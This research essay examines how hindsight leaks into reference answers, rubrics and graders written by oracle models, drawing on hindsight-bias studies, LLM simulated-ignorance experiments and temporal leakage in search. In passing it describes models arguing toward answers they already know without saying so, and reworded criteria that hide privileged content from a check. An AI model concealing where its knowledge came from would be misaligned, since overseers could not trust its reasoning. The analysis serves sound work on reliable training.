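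It is much weaker evidence about the kind of hindsight that matters for the woman on day two. The assistant's own table shows whether a television has 8K resolution, unless the resolution is left unspecified. The rater learns something that the user did not know but the assistant usually did, so luck plays little part. Nobody knows a culture result until it comes back, so an assistant that declared resistance without evidence will look wise to a rater who learns that the result was positive.

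Liang and colleagues also prove that as a rater sees further ahead, the gap between the rating and one based on the full consequences shrinks exponentially. The proof concerns the consequences that followed in one case, so seeing further ahead does not show whether a good outcome came from good advice or from luck.

Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so if an assistant wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would not have found out that they had missed a good purchase. If raters in training know no more than this, hindsight feedback discourages false promises but doesn't discourage the assistant from wrongly saying that nothing is suitable. The researchers also trained with a version that reveals all the hindsight information, which should catch this error.

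### Outcomes that nobody observed

Real decisions usually hide the result of the alternative. Stock prices are an exception, because they show what both buying and not buying would have earned, and a small investor's choice does not move them. A developer can therefore grade trading advice with a formula instead of a judge. *Trading-R1* (2025) bases its reward on

$$e = r - r^{(m)},$$

the stock's return minus the market's return over the same period. Advice to buy then earns nothing merely because the whole market rose. The stock's own luck remains, but it is independent of the advice and should average out over many decisions.

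Hospital records are harder to use because they show only what happened after the treatment the team chose. If the model advises waiting for the lab result but the team switched drugs that evening, a judge that grades the advice by the patient's recovery is grading whether it agreed with the team. More records would not fix this, because doctors' unrecorded reasons for their choices would still skew any comparison between patients who were switched and patients who waited.

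Predicting events avoids the problem because it doesn't involve comparing treatments. But many of the events that Turtel and colleagues ask about in their clinical work are staff decisions, such as starting a drug to raise blood pressure or giving a transfusion. A model can forecast these well by learning what doctors usually do, whether or not that helps the patient. Even a forecast of survival assumes the usual care. A patient may have a 95% chance of surviving only because the staff treat people like her aggressively, so treating her less because of the forecast would be dangerous.

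A simulator could in principle play out both waiting and switching many times for the woman on day two, so that a rater could compare the average results instead of judging a single result that may have been luck. *RLHS* does something like this for televisions, using a table that gives the outcome of each possible purchase. Simulating the choice about antibiotics would require knowing how often waiting does harm, which is what the doctors were unsure about.

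## Whether a writer who knows the outcome can set it aside

Nobody can replay the woman's stay, so a developer has only the record of what happened next, and the oracle has read it. Many developers tell the oracle to write as if it had seen only the past, as in the hospital system's prompt. Psychologists have given people the same instruction since the 1970s, and researchers have recently tried versions of it on language models. The instruction seldom works well, although almost none of these experiments involved writing a reference answer.

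### Judging the odds after the fact

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the experiments that started this research. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the account, while others also read a sentence stating which of four possible outcomes had occurred. Each of these other groups was given a different outcome, so most of the students in them were told a false one. All the students then gave a probability for each of the four outcomes.

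Students who read that the British won gave that outcome a probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% from those who read no ending. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, reading an outcome raised the probability given to it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats averaged 4.28 when the account had no ending, 5.78 when it ended in a British victory and 4.11 when it ended in a Gurkha victory. The point weights in a rubric are also relevance ratings, of much the same kind. A writer without the lab report would give 3 points for mentioning the woman's week in another hospital. An oracle that has read about the resistant organism may give 5, and the wording of the criterion would not reveal the difference.

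In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were told to answer as they would have without it. The average rise was still 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment, and the relevance ratings shifted as well. The effect varied a lot between events. Fischhoff's figures work out at about 1 point for the war and 13 to 14 points for two psychotherapy cases. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who had read no ending would answer, and their guesses rose by 8.7 points. Anyone who checks reference answers knowing the outcome has a similar task.

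FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, which had 890 participants, is the most relevant of the three because it repeated the experiment in which participants were told to ignore the ending.

### Judging other people's decisions

Grading an answer is closer to judging a decision than to estimating odds. In five studies, Baron and Hershey gave undergraduates everything a decision-maker had known, plus the result. The students rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Most of the students the researchers asked agreed that outcomes should not count, but they still let outcomes affect their ratings.

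Experts do this in their own field too. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that temporary harm became permanent or the reverse. Severity changed the judgments in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the harm became permanent, and rose by 28 points when it became temporary. A grader that reads the woman's later record is in the same position as those reviewers.

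Warning people about hindsight bias does little. *Hindsight bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a city that had decided against paying someone to watch a drawbridge. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought the risk of a flood called for precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and got an explicit warning against hindsight, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

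### What helps people

Explaining how things could have gone otherwise works better than a warning. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that it reduced hindsight bias but didn't remove it. But Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways the Gurkha war might have ended differently became more biased, apparently because they found the list hard to write and concluded that the other endings were unlikely. A developer could ask an oracle for one or two reasons why the culture might have been negative before it writes the reference, but these experiments don't show whether that would help a language model.

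*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports the most encouraging result. Participants who were shown the outcome and told to disregard it rated it 58.85% likely on average, compared with 49.83% among people who had never seen it. When the same participants reread the scenario without the outcome, their average fell to 49.22%, even though they still knew what had happened. Salmen and colleagues suggest that people treat an outcome as relevant when the experimenter includes it in the text, even if they are told to disregard it.

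The participants had just read a description of hindsight bias, so some may have lowered their estimates because they knew they were supposed to. The average can also return to normal when some people overcorrect and others barely adjust. Still, the result suggests that knowing an outcome biases people less than having it in front of them, and an oracle has the outcome in its prompt as it writes.

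### When the fact is in the prompt

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports the experiment that is probably closest to an oracle's task. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They then asked each model about the same cases with those details removed. This shows exactly what the model would have answered without the information, which no experiment on people can do.

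The table gives the average distance between the two answers, in log-odds of "yes" over "no". The distance would be zero if the pretense of ignorance were perfect.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

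Every instruction moved the models further from their own blind answers, and the request to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. With that request, Qwen's odds of a "yes" typically differed from its blind odds by a factor of about 235, compared with about 4 when there was no instruction. The redacted copy also failed, although it resembles the second reading that worked for Salmen's participants.

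These numbers overstate the practical harm, because a large change in log-odds may not change the answer when a model is already nearly certain. Most of the instructions also reduced systematic favoritism towards particular groups, while making the models more likely to answer "yes" in general. Both models are now old, and developers train models heavily on the subject of race. Models might handle a lab result differently, perhaps worse, because it is relevant to the question.

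Giving the model an answer from a copy that had never seen the details did work. Both models usually adopted that answer, and the distance was smaller than when they were given no instruction. In a separate test on disputes between the user and someone else, the models overrode the blind copy's answer more often when it sided against the user.

A pipeline could do the same by having a blind copy of the oracle draft the reference. The informed oracle would then have to leave the draft alone. If it kept only the drafts that matched the outcome, it would again be selecting lucky guesses.

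### When the fact is in the weights

Most tests of whether language models can set aside a known outcome concern knowledge from pretraining. To test forecasting on past events, a developer may tell the model to answer as of an earlier date, even though its training data cover what happened next.

Models can suppress some of this knowledge more easily than the rest. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues gave models a false knowledge cutoff and two possible answers, one that fit the cutoff and one that fit the present. When the question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer 82.5% of the time. The rate fell to 19.2% when the question didn't mention the later event that had changed the answer. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but models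 tended to answer 2021, when the Games took place after a pandemic delay.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested probability forecasts instead. It told nine models to forecast Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 resolved after the latest. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both sets equally well, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions.

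Early forecasts by Metaculus users were about equally good on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the newer questions weren't much harder. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scoring 0.136 against 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions about events after both models' training data ended.

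Three models trained for reasoning kept a larger advantage than the other six, 0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the advantages were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning did not mention later events. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning teaches such models to argue towards an answer they already have. They may also remember more, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

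Gao and colleagues found the opposite. On the questions with a hidden cause, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 about 14%. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. To answer "2020", a model only has to notice that the pandemic came after its cutoff and pick the other option, which it can do while knowing what happened. To forecast honestly, it has to give the probability it would have given without that knowledge, which it can't work out by being careful about dates. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that adding a recall step before the answer helps most on the hidden-cause questions, which fits this explanation.

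### Wording the rule, and training a model to follow it

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of stating a cutoff. Models leaked less after an explicit rule, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", than after "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and they leaked less when the rule came before the question. Christian and Mazor similarly found that asking a model to imagine not knowing something did more harm than telling it to ignore it. An oracle's prompt should probably state what the writer may use instead of asking it to play someone who has not read the rest of the record.

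Their tests build on a benchmark by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, which covers stock prediction, question answering, and the generation of Wikipedia events and scientific publications. It pairs a leakage rate with a measure of quality, and models frequently broke the cutoff across the tasks. For long texts, Ding and colleagues split the answer into separate claims and count the share that nobody could have verified before the cutoff. For questions about a single event, they count any answer that matches what happened. These are their leakage rates for questions, in percent, by how long before the event they set the cutoff:

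| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after critique training | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

This measure counts a correct forecast as a leak. Forecasts made without knowing the outcome would be right more often a day ahead than a month ahead, so the steep declines for GPT-5.4 and Claude may partly reflect good forecasting. Ding and colleagues instead take the high rates at one day as a sign that models handle nearby dates badly. Gemini's rate barely changes, which looks more like recall.

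The last row of the table shows the effect of Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning. In this method, GPT-5.4 reads a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, explains any violation of the cutoff, and gives a verdict. The student learns to reproduce these critiques through SFT. Afterwards it answers questions without writing a critique.

Training reduced average leakage by 41.89 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 37.79 for the 14B version. Both averages combine a very large drop on questions with a much smaller one on Wikipedia-style text. For the 7B model, leakage fell from 76.75% to 0.75% on questions and from 21.82% to 14.04% on text. Putting a few examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the 7B model's leakage on questions to 21.75%.

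The 0.75% is too low to be convincing. It is three correct answers in 400, and someone who knew the news up to the previous day would surely get more right. The model may have learned to decline such questions or to avoid the answer it remembers, and the main results don't measure the quality of its answers to them. The improvement on text is smaller but more convincing, because the accuracy of the claims also rose, from 61.67% to 66.24%.

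In one variation, the critiques checked only whether claims were true, not when anyone could have known them, and leakage on text stayed at 22.01%. This matters for hindsight references because a true statement such as "The culture grew a resistant organism" would pass that check even if nobody could have known it at the time.

### Making the model ignorant

If instructions are unreliable, a developer can try to take the knowledge away, and hiding the date removes some of it. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly summaries of economic data and asked them to predict the market. Adding the date to an otherwise anonymous summary made models more pessimistic about crisis months than about calm ones. This happened in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. When Jia put a false date on the data, the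 newer models' pessimism tended to follow the date. They were apparently relying on what they remembered about that period, even though the data came from a different one.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) controls what a model can look up. It replays 216 settled Polymarket questions and lets the model search an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The database returns only items written before the cutoff, so the method doesn't rely on the model to ignore later ones. The archive also never changes, whereas date-filtered searches of the live web can let later information through. Restricting the search doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so Ye and colleagues used nine models that were older than the events.

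Searching improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. On entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one, searching made forecasts worse on balance because the models mistook fans' excitement for evidence.

Hindsight still affects which questions *Hindcast* uses. An automated judge that knew how each market had ended rated how well the archive supported that outcome, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets with strong support. In an ordinary sample of events, posts would more often point to the wrong outcome, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of searching.

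The only sure way to keep knowledge of the outcome out of a model's weights is to train a new model on older text. Ye and colleagues cite DatedGPT, which divides its training text by year, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff. The woman's reference answer should not require this, because her lab report is very unlikely to be in any model's pretraining data. A writer whose prompt leaves out the report therefore does not know the result.

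### From forecasters to writers

Hindsight could be more or less of a problem for the hospital oracle than in these experiments. The oracle is prompted to use the future to choose a question and list supporting events, then to ignore the future while writing the answer. If Salmen and colleagues are right about why people fail to set an outcome aside, this makes the problem worse, because the prompt marks the outcome as relevant. But hindsight could also matter less, because a reference answer can mention that resistance is possible without giving a number for hindsight to distort.

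Models are good at obeying rules about wording, as shown by the reasoning in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which didn't mention later events. So most reference answers will probably avoid mentioning the future but still lean towards what happened in their emphasis and confidence.

The harm from that depends on what the student copies. Suppose an honest writer would put the chance of a positive culture at 30%, and knowing the result moves the figure nine points towards it, about as much as in Fischhoff's second experiment. References for the thirty positive patients then give 39%, and those for the seventy negative patients give 21%. The average is

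$$0.3 \times 39\% + 0.7 \times 21\% = 26.4\%,$$

which is not far from the truth. Hindsight bias in stated probabilities largely cancels out when the data include both outcomes in their natural proportions. It doesn't cancel if the pipeline keeps only patients who did well, or asks about resistance only when resistance turned out to matter.

Recommendations are more vulnerable to hindsight. If the right policy is to switch drugs once the risk reaches 35%, an honest writer would advise waiting in all hundred cases, while the biased writer would advise switching in the thirty where the cultures were positive. A student model trained on the biased writer's references would recommend switching about 30% of the time, for no reason found in the charts.

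### Giving the oracle a false future

Fischhoff's false endings and the twin cases of Caplan and colleagues suggest a direct way to measure whether the oracle can set the outcome aside. A researcher would fix the question in advance and prepare two later records for each chart, one with a positive culture and one with a negative. The researcher would then choose at random which record the oracle reads before it writes a reference under its usual instruction. Another model would read the chart and the reference and guess which record the oracle had seen.

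If the oracle really sets the outcome aside, those guesses will be right half the time. If they are right 80% of the time, the references contain at least

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28$$

bits of information about the future, out of a possible 1. This is the same mutual information that limits what a student can learn, and the coin toss ensures that none of it comes from the chart. A score near 50% would be weaker evidence, since the guesser might miss clues that a student would pick up over thousands of examples.

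References written without a later record would show which way the informed references had shifted, and whether the instruction had changed them in other respects, as it did for Christian and Mazor's models. The design also works for rubrics, where the comparison is between the points given to each criterion, and for graders, who would mark the same answer twice with different later records. It requires no training, so it would take much less compute than training a second policy on rubrics written without a later record.

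A believable false record is hard to write. If the researcher changed only the lab result, the switch to meropenem and every later note about the infection would contradict it. The researcher could end both records shortly after the lab report, but the shorter records might lead them to underestimate the bias of an oracle that normally reads nine days of notes.

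## How references and rubrics are checked for leakage and answerability

Telling an oracle to ignore the outcome seldom works, so developers need to check what it writes. They also need to check what the student reads, because a careful reference is of little use if the prompt already reveals the outcome. Most published checks look for facts from after the cutoff, which is a different test from answerability, so a criterion can pass one and fail the other.

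### The patient's chart

The simplest check compares each record's timestamp with the cutoff. It catches a progress note from day five, but not the discharge time that a MIMIC row may store next to the time of arrival. The check also depends on which time the database recorded. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, an article on hospital prediction models, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish when staff collect a sample from when the lab produces the result and when clinicians can see it. Staff took the woman's blood before the evening of day two, and the lab reported on day three. If the database files the result under the time of the blood draw, a timestamp filter will leave the resistant organism in the day-two prompt. Yang and colleagues want developers to rebuild the record as clinicians could see it at the time and then freeze it.

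Even a perfectly rebuilt chart can reveal an answer. Suppose a nurse writes "home tomorrow if she stays well" on the morning of day eight, and the patient goes home on day nine. The note belongs in any prompt whose cutoff is later than the note, but asking whether the patient is ready to leave would then test only whether the model can find it.

Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage because the timing is valid and the model is using a judgment that somebody has already made. They cite an early sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 0.47 when researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. An updated version lost only about 0.02 under a similar restriction, so developers have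 to measure the effect for each system.

Deleting such notes would make the chart unlike those the model will read in use. It is probably better to keep them and move the cutoff for a discharge question to before the first note that mentions the plan.

### Pages from a search engine

In forecasting, the visible past often includes web pages, and developers commonly use a search engine's date filter to exclude later ones. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this kind of filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set each search to return only pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model given the true answer then scored each page from 0 to 4, where 0 meant that the page contained nothing relevant from after the cutoff. The table gives the share of questions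 with at least one page that reached each of the other levels.

| Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but no help (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some of the pages had changed since their publication. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2017 database that had since been updated to list launches through 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a December 2023 launch. The date printed on a page doesn't always reveal such changes. One page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak information by not mentioning an event. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war,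 a reader can infer that none had started by 2024.

The shares in the table depend on how many pages a forecaster reads and are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. With 99 pages per question, a judge that wrongly gave a 4 to one clean page in 200 would flag 39% of the questions that had no such leak. Two people checked the judge on 134 documents and found it fairly reliable at recognizing pages that gave the answer. But their sample included at least 19 documents for each score, so it provides little evidence of how often the judge would raise false alarms among tens of thousands of ordinary pages.

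The effect on forecasts is better evidence. On 93 questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages with a score of 0, about the same as with no pages. With pages that scored 3 or 4, its Brier score was 0.108. A developer who trained a model on such pages would reward it for looking up the answer.

The problem is worse for older cutoffs. About 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% for 2025. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web, which *Hindcast* and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* both use in some form. A frozen archive prevents updates, but when the press reports an event late, an article from before the supposed resolution date may already contain the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* therefore uses only articles from at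 least a month before that date.

### The wording of the question

The same project gives the clearest figures on questions that contain their own answers. Its question writer, DeepSeek-V3, was explicitly told not to reveal the answer, but more than 40% of the 157,260 questions that passed the earlier filters contained it word for word. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these. A search for the exact answer then removed the rest, about 6,800 questions.

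Leakage into the prompt can harm training as well as inflate test scores. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

An exact search misses leaks that reveal the answer in other words. For example, one published question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The search would miss a background note that identified her only by her previous job, though the second model might catch it.

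### The claims in a reference

A reference answer usually contains several claims, and only some of them may come from after the cutoff. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's reasoning into single claims and estimate the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. For some types of claim, the type alone determines whether the claim leaks. For the others, the system searches online for dated sources.

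The method also measures how much each claim matters. It runs the model many times with different subsets of the claims, and records how much the prediction changes on average when a given claim is present. Call that influence $\phi_i$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ comes from after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The leakage rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

Suppose the woman's reference answer gives three reasons to expect resistance. Her lack of response raises the estimate by 5 percentage points, her stay in another hospital by 15, and the culture result by 60. Only one of the three claims, the culture result, is a leak, but it accounts for 60 of the 80 points, so the leakage rate is 75%.

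Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,769 yes/no forecasting questions. Of these, 827 resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes. The leakage rate on those 827 questions was below 1% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search. This supports El Lahib and colleagues' findings by a different method.

They also built a system that discards late claims, searches again for replacements, and writes its final answer using only the remaining claims. On older questions, it cut Qwen3.5-35B's leakage rate from 13.1% to 1.8% and lowered its accuracy, defined as one minus the Brier score, by 1.5 points.

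The drop in performance varied between tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell from 0.835 to 0.818 for predicting Supreme Court decisions, from 0.724 to 0.613 for ranking stocks during the first months of Covid, and from 0.889 to 0.695 for basketball players' salaries. Zhang and colleagues say the drop was largest for stocks, but by their own figures it was largest for salaries. They treat these drops as the part of apparent skill that came from leaks. Some of the loss may instead come from discarding valid evidence. The method dates vague claims as late as possible, so a claim about "2023" counts as known only on December 31.

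A hospital version of the check would be simpler, since it could look up each claim in the chart. For the woman's reference, it would keep "she has not responded" and delete the sentence about the culture. It would also keep the unhedged "Switch to meropenem", because a recommendation has no date to check. It would miss later facts that influenced the writer but never appeared in the text, as happened in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

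A check on wording can also make leakage harder to see. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to propose research ideas from a handful of related papers. The oracle reads a later paper that built on them and writes criteria for a good proposal. In one version, the model being trained first writes its own training examples with those criteria in the prompt. All 50 outputs in a test referred to the criteria. The researchers then reworded the criteria in the prompt as things the model had already noticed in the literature, and none of the next 50 outputs referred to them.

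Chen and colleagues report this as zero leakage, but the share of criteria that the outputs met rose from 84% to 100%. The outputs still contained the privileged content and had lost only the references to its source. A student model that learns from these examples will state the same insights without having the information that produced them.

### Earlier attempts to clean references

Researchers in text generation encountered the same problem before anyone used language models as oracles. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray usually compares it with the patient's previous one and may write that fluid around the lung "has decreased". A model that trains on this report but sees only the new image learns to invent comparisons. In 2022, Vignav Ramesh and colleagues removed such phrases from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. They tried rewriting the reports with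 GPT-3 and also trained a smaller model to delete words that referred to earlier scans. They then retrained an existing report generator on the cleaned text. The similarity between its reports and the reference reports, measured by BERTScore, rose by a modest 2.57 percentage points. Similarity measures only indirectly how often a model still describes a scan it has not seen.

Ankur Parikh and colleagues released ToTTo, a dataset of table descriptions, in 2020. Sentences on Wikipedia often add facts that the table beside them does not contain, so human annotators deleted the unsupported phrases and edited what was left, producing more than 120,000 training examples. Even when trained on these cleaned references, models wrote fluently but still often added facts of their own. Ondřej Dušek and colleagues had found in 2019, though, that cleaning a set of restaurant descriptions improved the accuracy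 of the generated content by up to 97%.

In later work on X-rays, Oishi Banerjee and colleagues used DPO in 2024 to teach a model to prefer reports without invented comparisons, which cut the number of lines containing them by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Microsoft's MAIRA-2, from the same year, instead takes the earlier scan and its report as inputs, so it has something to compare the new scan with.

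In the woman's case, nobody can give the model information about what happened later, so the only option is to edit the reference. An editor can change "the fluid has decreased" to "there is a small amount of fluid" without losing anything visible in the image. But once the editor deletes the culture result, someone still has to decide how strongly the remaining text should suggest resistance.

### One rubric for each side of the cutoff

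Rubrics need their own checks because a criterion can depend on the future without stating later facts. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, address this with two rubrics. Their system scores quantum computing research proposals from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including novelty and importance. Rubric A produces the reference scores and lets the scorer use the finished paper, later discussion and citations. The student model applies Rubric B, which allows only the proposal and the literature available at the time.

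The student's weights never change. When its scores differ from the reference scores, a teacher model, given the later evidence, identifies why and proposes a change to Rubric B or to a short collection of lessons. Another model rejects any change that mentions later results, citation counts or reference scores, requires information unavailable at the time, or fits only one paper. A change that passes this screen must also reduce the student's error on proposals other than those that prompted it.

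In one case, the student kept giving new arrangements of known methods top marks for novelty. The revised rubric reserves a 3 for a new basic component or formal object and gives a 2 for a new workflow. Anyone who has the proposal and the earlier literature can apply that rule.

Rubric B is the same for every proposal, so it cannot reveal what happened to any one of them. Hindsight enters only through general lessons, which can still make a score worse. On one test proposal, the new rubric corrected the novelty score but lowered a generality score that had been right.

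Fan and colleagues also ran a comparison that CLR-voyance lacks, in which the teacher revised the rubric without seeing the later evidence:

| Version (GPT-5.4-mini) | Average error in scores | Preferred proposal predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 0.292 | 56.7% |
| Teacher without hindsight | 0.242 | 53.3% |
| Teacher with hindsight | 0.233 | 66.7% |

About 85% of the improvement in scoring came without showing the teacher what happened next. Even that version apparently learned from errors measured against Rubric A, so the comparison doesn't fully remove hindsight. Hindsight mattered more for predicting which of two proposals the research community would prefer, but the difference between the two teachers may be just four pairs. All the reported percentages for that task are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests the test had 30 pairs. The correct answers also came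 from language models that had read about the community's later response, which gave an obvious advantage to a teacher with the same kind of evidence.

### Criteria drawn from later papers

IdeaAnchor writes a separate rubric for each case and tries to keep it from requiring the later paper's idea. The prompt tells the oracle to base the criteria on the earlier papers and to accept different solutions. For example, a criterion about method should require that a proposal "addresses the encoding challenge", not that it "uses Fourier features".

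This rule is sensible, but the oracle has access to the later paper's proposal when it writes the criteria. The published example concerns training a model across many computers when some of them send bad data. One criterion requires "adaptive clipping" that depends on the share of faulty computers, which is the later paper's technique. A proposal that solved the problem in another way could not meet it. For the test set, experts then edited the criteria so that they would "faithfully reflect the paper's contribution", which works against the rule.

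The student's prompts also depend on hindsight, because each contains the five to seven earlier papers that most influenced the later one. Chen and colleagues asked the papers' authors whether these lists were right, and 16 of the 20 who replied were satisfied. But a more accurate list also leaks more, because a researcher at the time would not have known which papers to combine. In a small study where the system searched for papers itself, the weaker proposals combined relevant work without defining a clear problem to solve.

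An alternative is to compare forecasts directly with later papers, using a fixed rubric. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the recent papers on a topic and asks for five ideas. For each idea, a search finds the ten most similar papers from the following months. A judge scores each paper against the idea from 0 to 3 on the problem, the method and how specifically the paper carries out the idea. A paper counts as a match if it scores at least 5 for problem and method together and at least 2 for specificity.

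No oracle can tailor this rubric to a known result, but broad ideas have an advantage because they can match many papers. With the best prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 94.9% of tests, compared with 75.6% for the stronger GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, made without knowledge of the matches, found that Qwen2.5's ideas were broader. Li and colleagues can't say how much of the difference breadth explains, but training on such a reward would encourage a model to be vague.

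### When a criterion is too obvious

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which also turns papers into training questions, uses "leakage" for nearly the opposite problem. It counts a criterion as leaked if someone could infer it from the question alone. In the woman's case, "notes that she still has a fever" would be a leak, because a model could earn the points by repeating the prompt. To avoid this, *PaperGym* bases each question on a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer on the paper's method and experiments. By the paper's own measure, 3.7% of its criteria leak, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in five other datasets.

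DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote PaperGym's criteria and judged whether they were too obvious, which may have made PaperGym's dataset look better. A bigger limitation is that the measure cannot distinguish a demanding criterion from one that is impossible to meet. GPT-5.1 scored about 37% on PaperGym's test of methods and 34% on its test of experiments, but between 62% and 77% on three tests by other groups. The low scores could mean that meeting the criteria takes insight, or that it requires guessing choices the source papers' authors happened to make.

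The grader makes the second possibility more likely because it is given the reference answer and told to fail an answer that "lacks specific technical details that are present in the reference answer". This can make a fair criterion unanswerable. The published prompt for IdeaAnchor's grader avoids this by including only the proposal and the criteria.

PaperGym does offer some evidence on whether a rubric writer needs to see the solution. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation and varied what the teacher saw:

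| What the teacher saw | Methods test | Experiments test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.76 | 8.58 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 13.19 | 10.24 |
| Criteria written with the reference answer | 12.29 | 9.34 |
| The ten best criteria from both sets | 14.16 | 10.45 |
| The reference answer | 13.08 | 9.57 |
| The ten best criteria and the reference answer | 13.81 | 9.17 |

The student model learned more from criteria whose writer had not seen the solution than from criteria whose writer had. Combining the two sets worked best, though this may be partly because the researchers then had twice as many criteria to choose from. Adding the reference answer to the rubric made the results worse. The differences are only about a point, come from one small model, and don't show what would happen if the criteria were used as a reward. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a rubric's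 writer must know how things turned out.

After a further stage of GRPO with the rubric as the reward, judges preferred the trained model's plans to the untrained model's for novelty in 80.0% of comparisons, up from 63.2%. For scientific soundness, the figure fell from 72.0% to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer answers that try to match more criteria.

### One criterion in three wordings

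A rubric writer has some freedom to move a criterion between the impossible and the obvious. The invented rubric for the woman gave 4 points for an answer that "identifies the organism as resistant". An oracle that has read her record could word the same concern in three ways:

| Criterion | Names | Can a reader of the chart meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Identifies the organism as resistant" | The later event | Only by guessing |
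| "Recommends switching to meropenem tonight" | The action it justified | Some would, while others would wait |
| "Explains that her recent hospital stay makes resistance more likely" | The risk visible beforehand | Yes |

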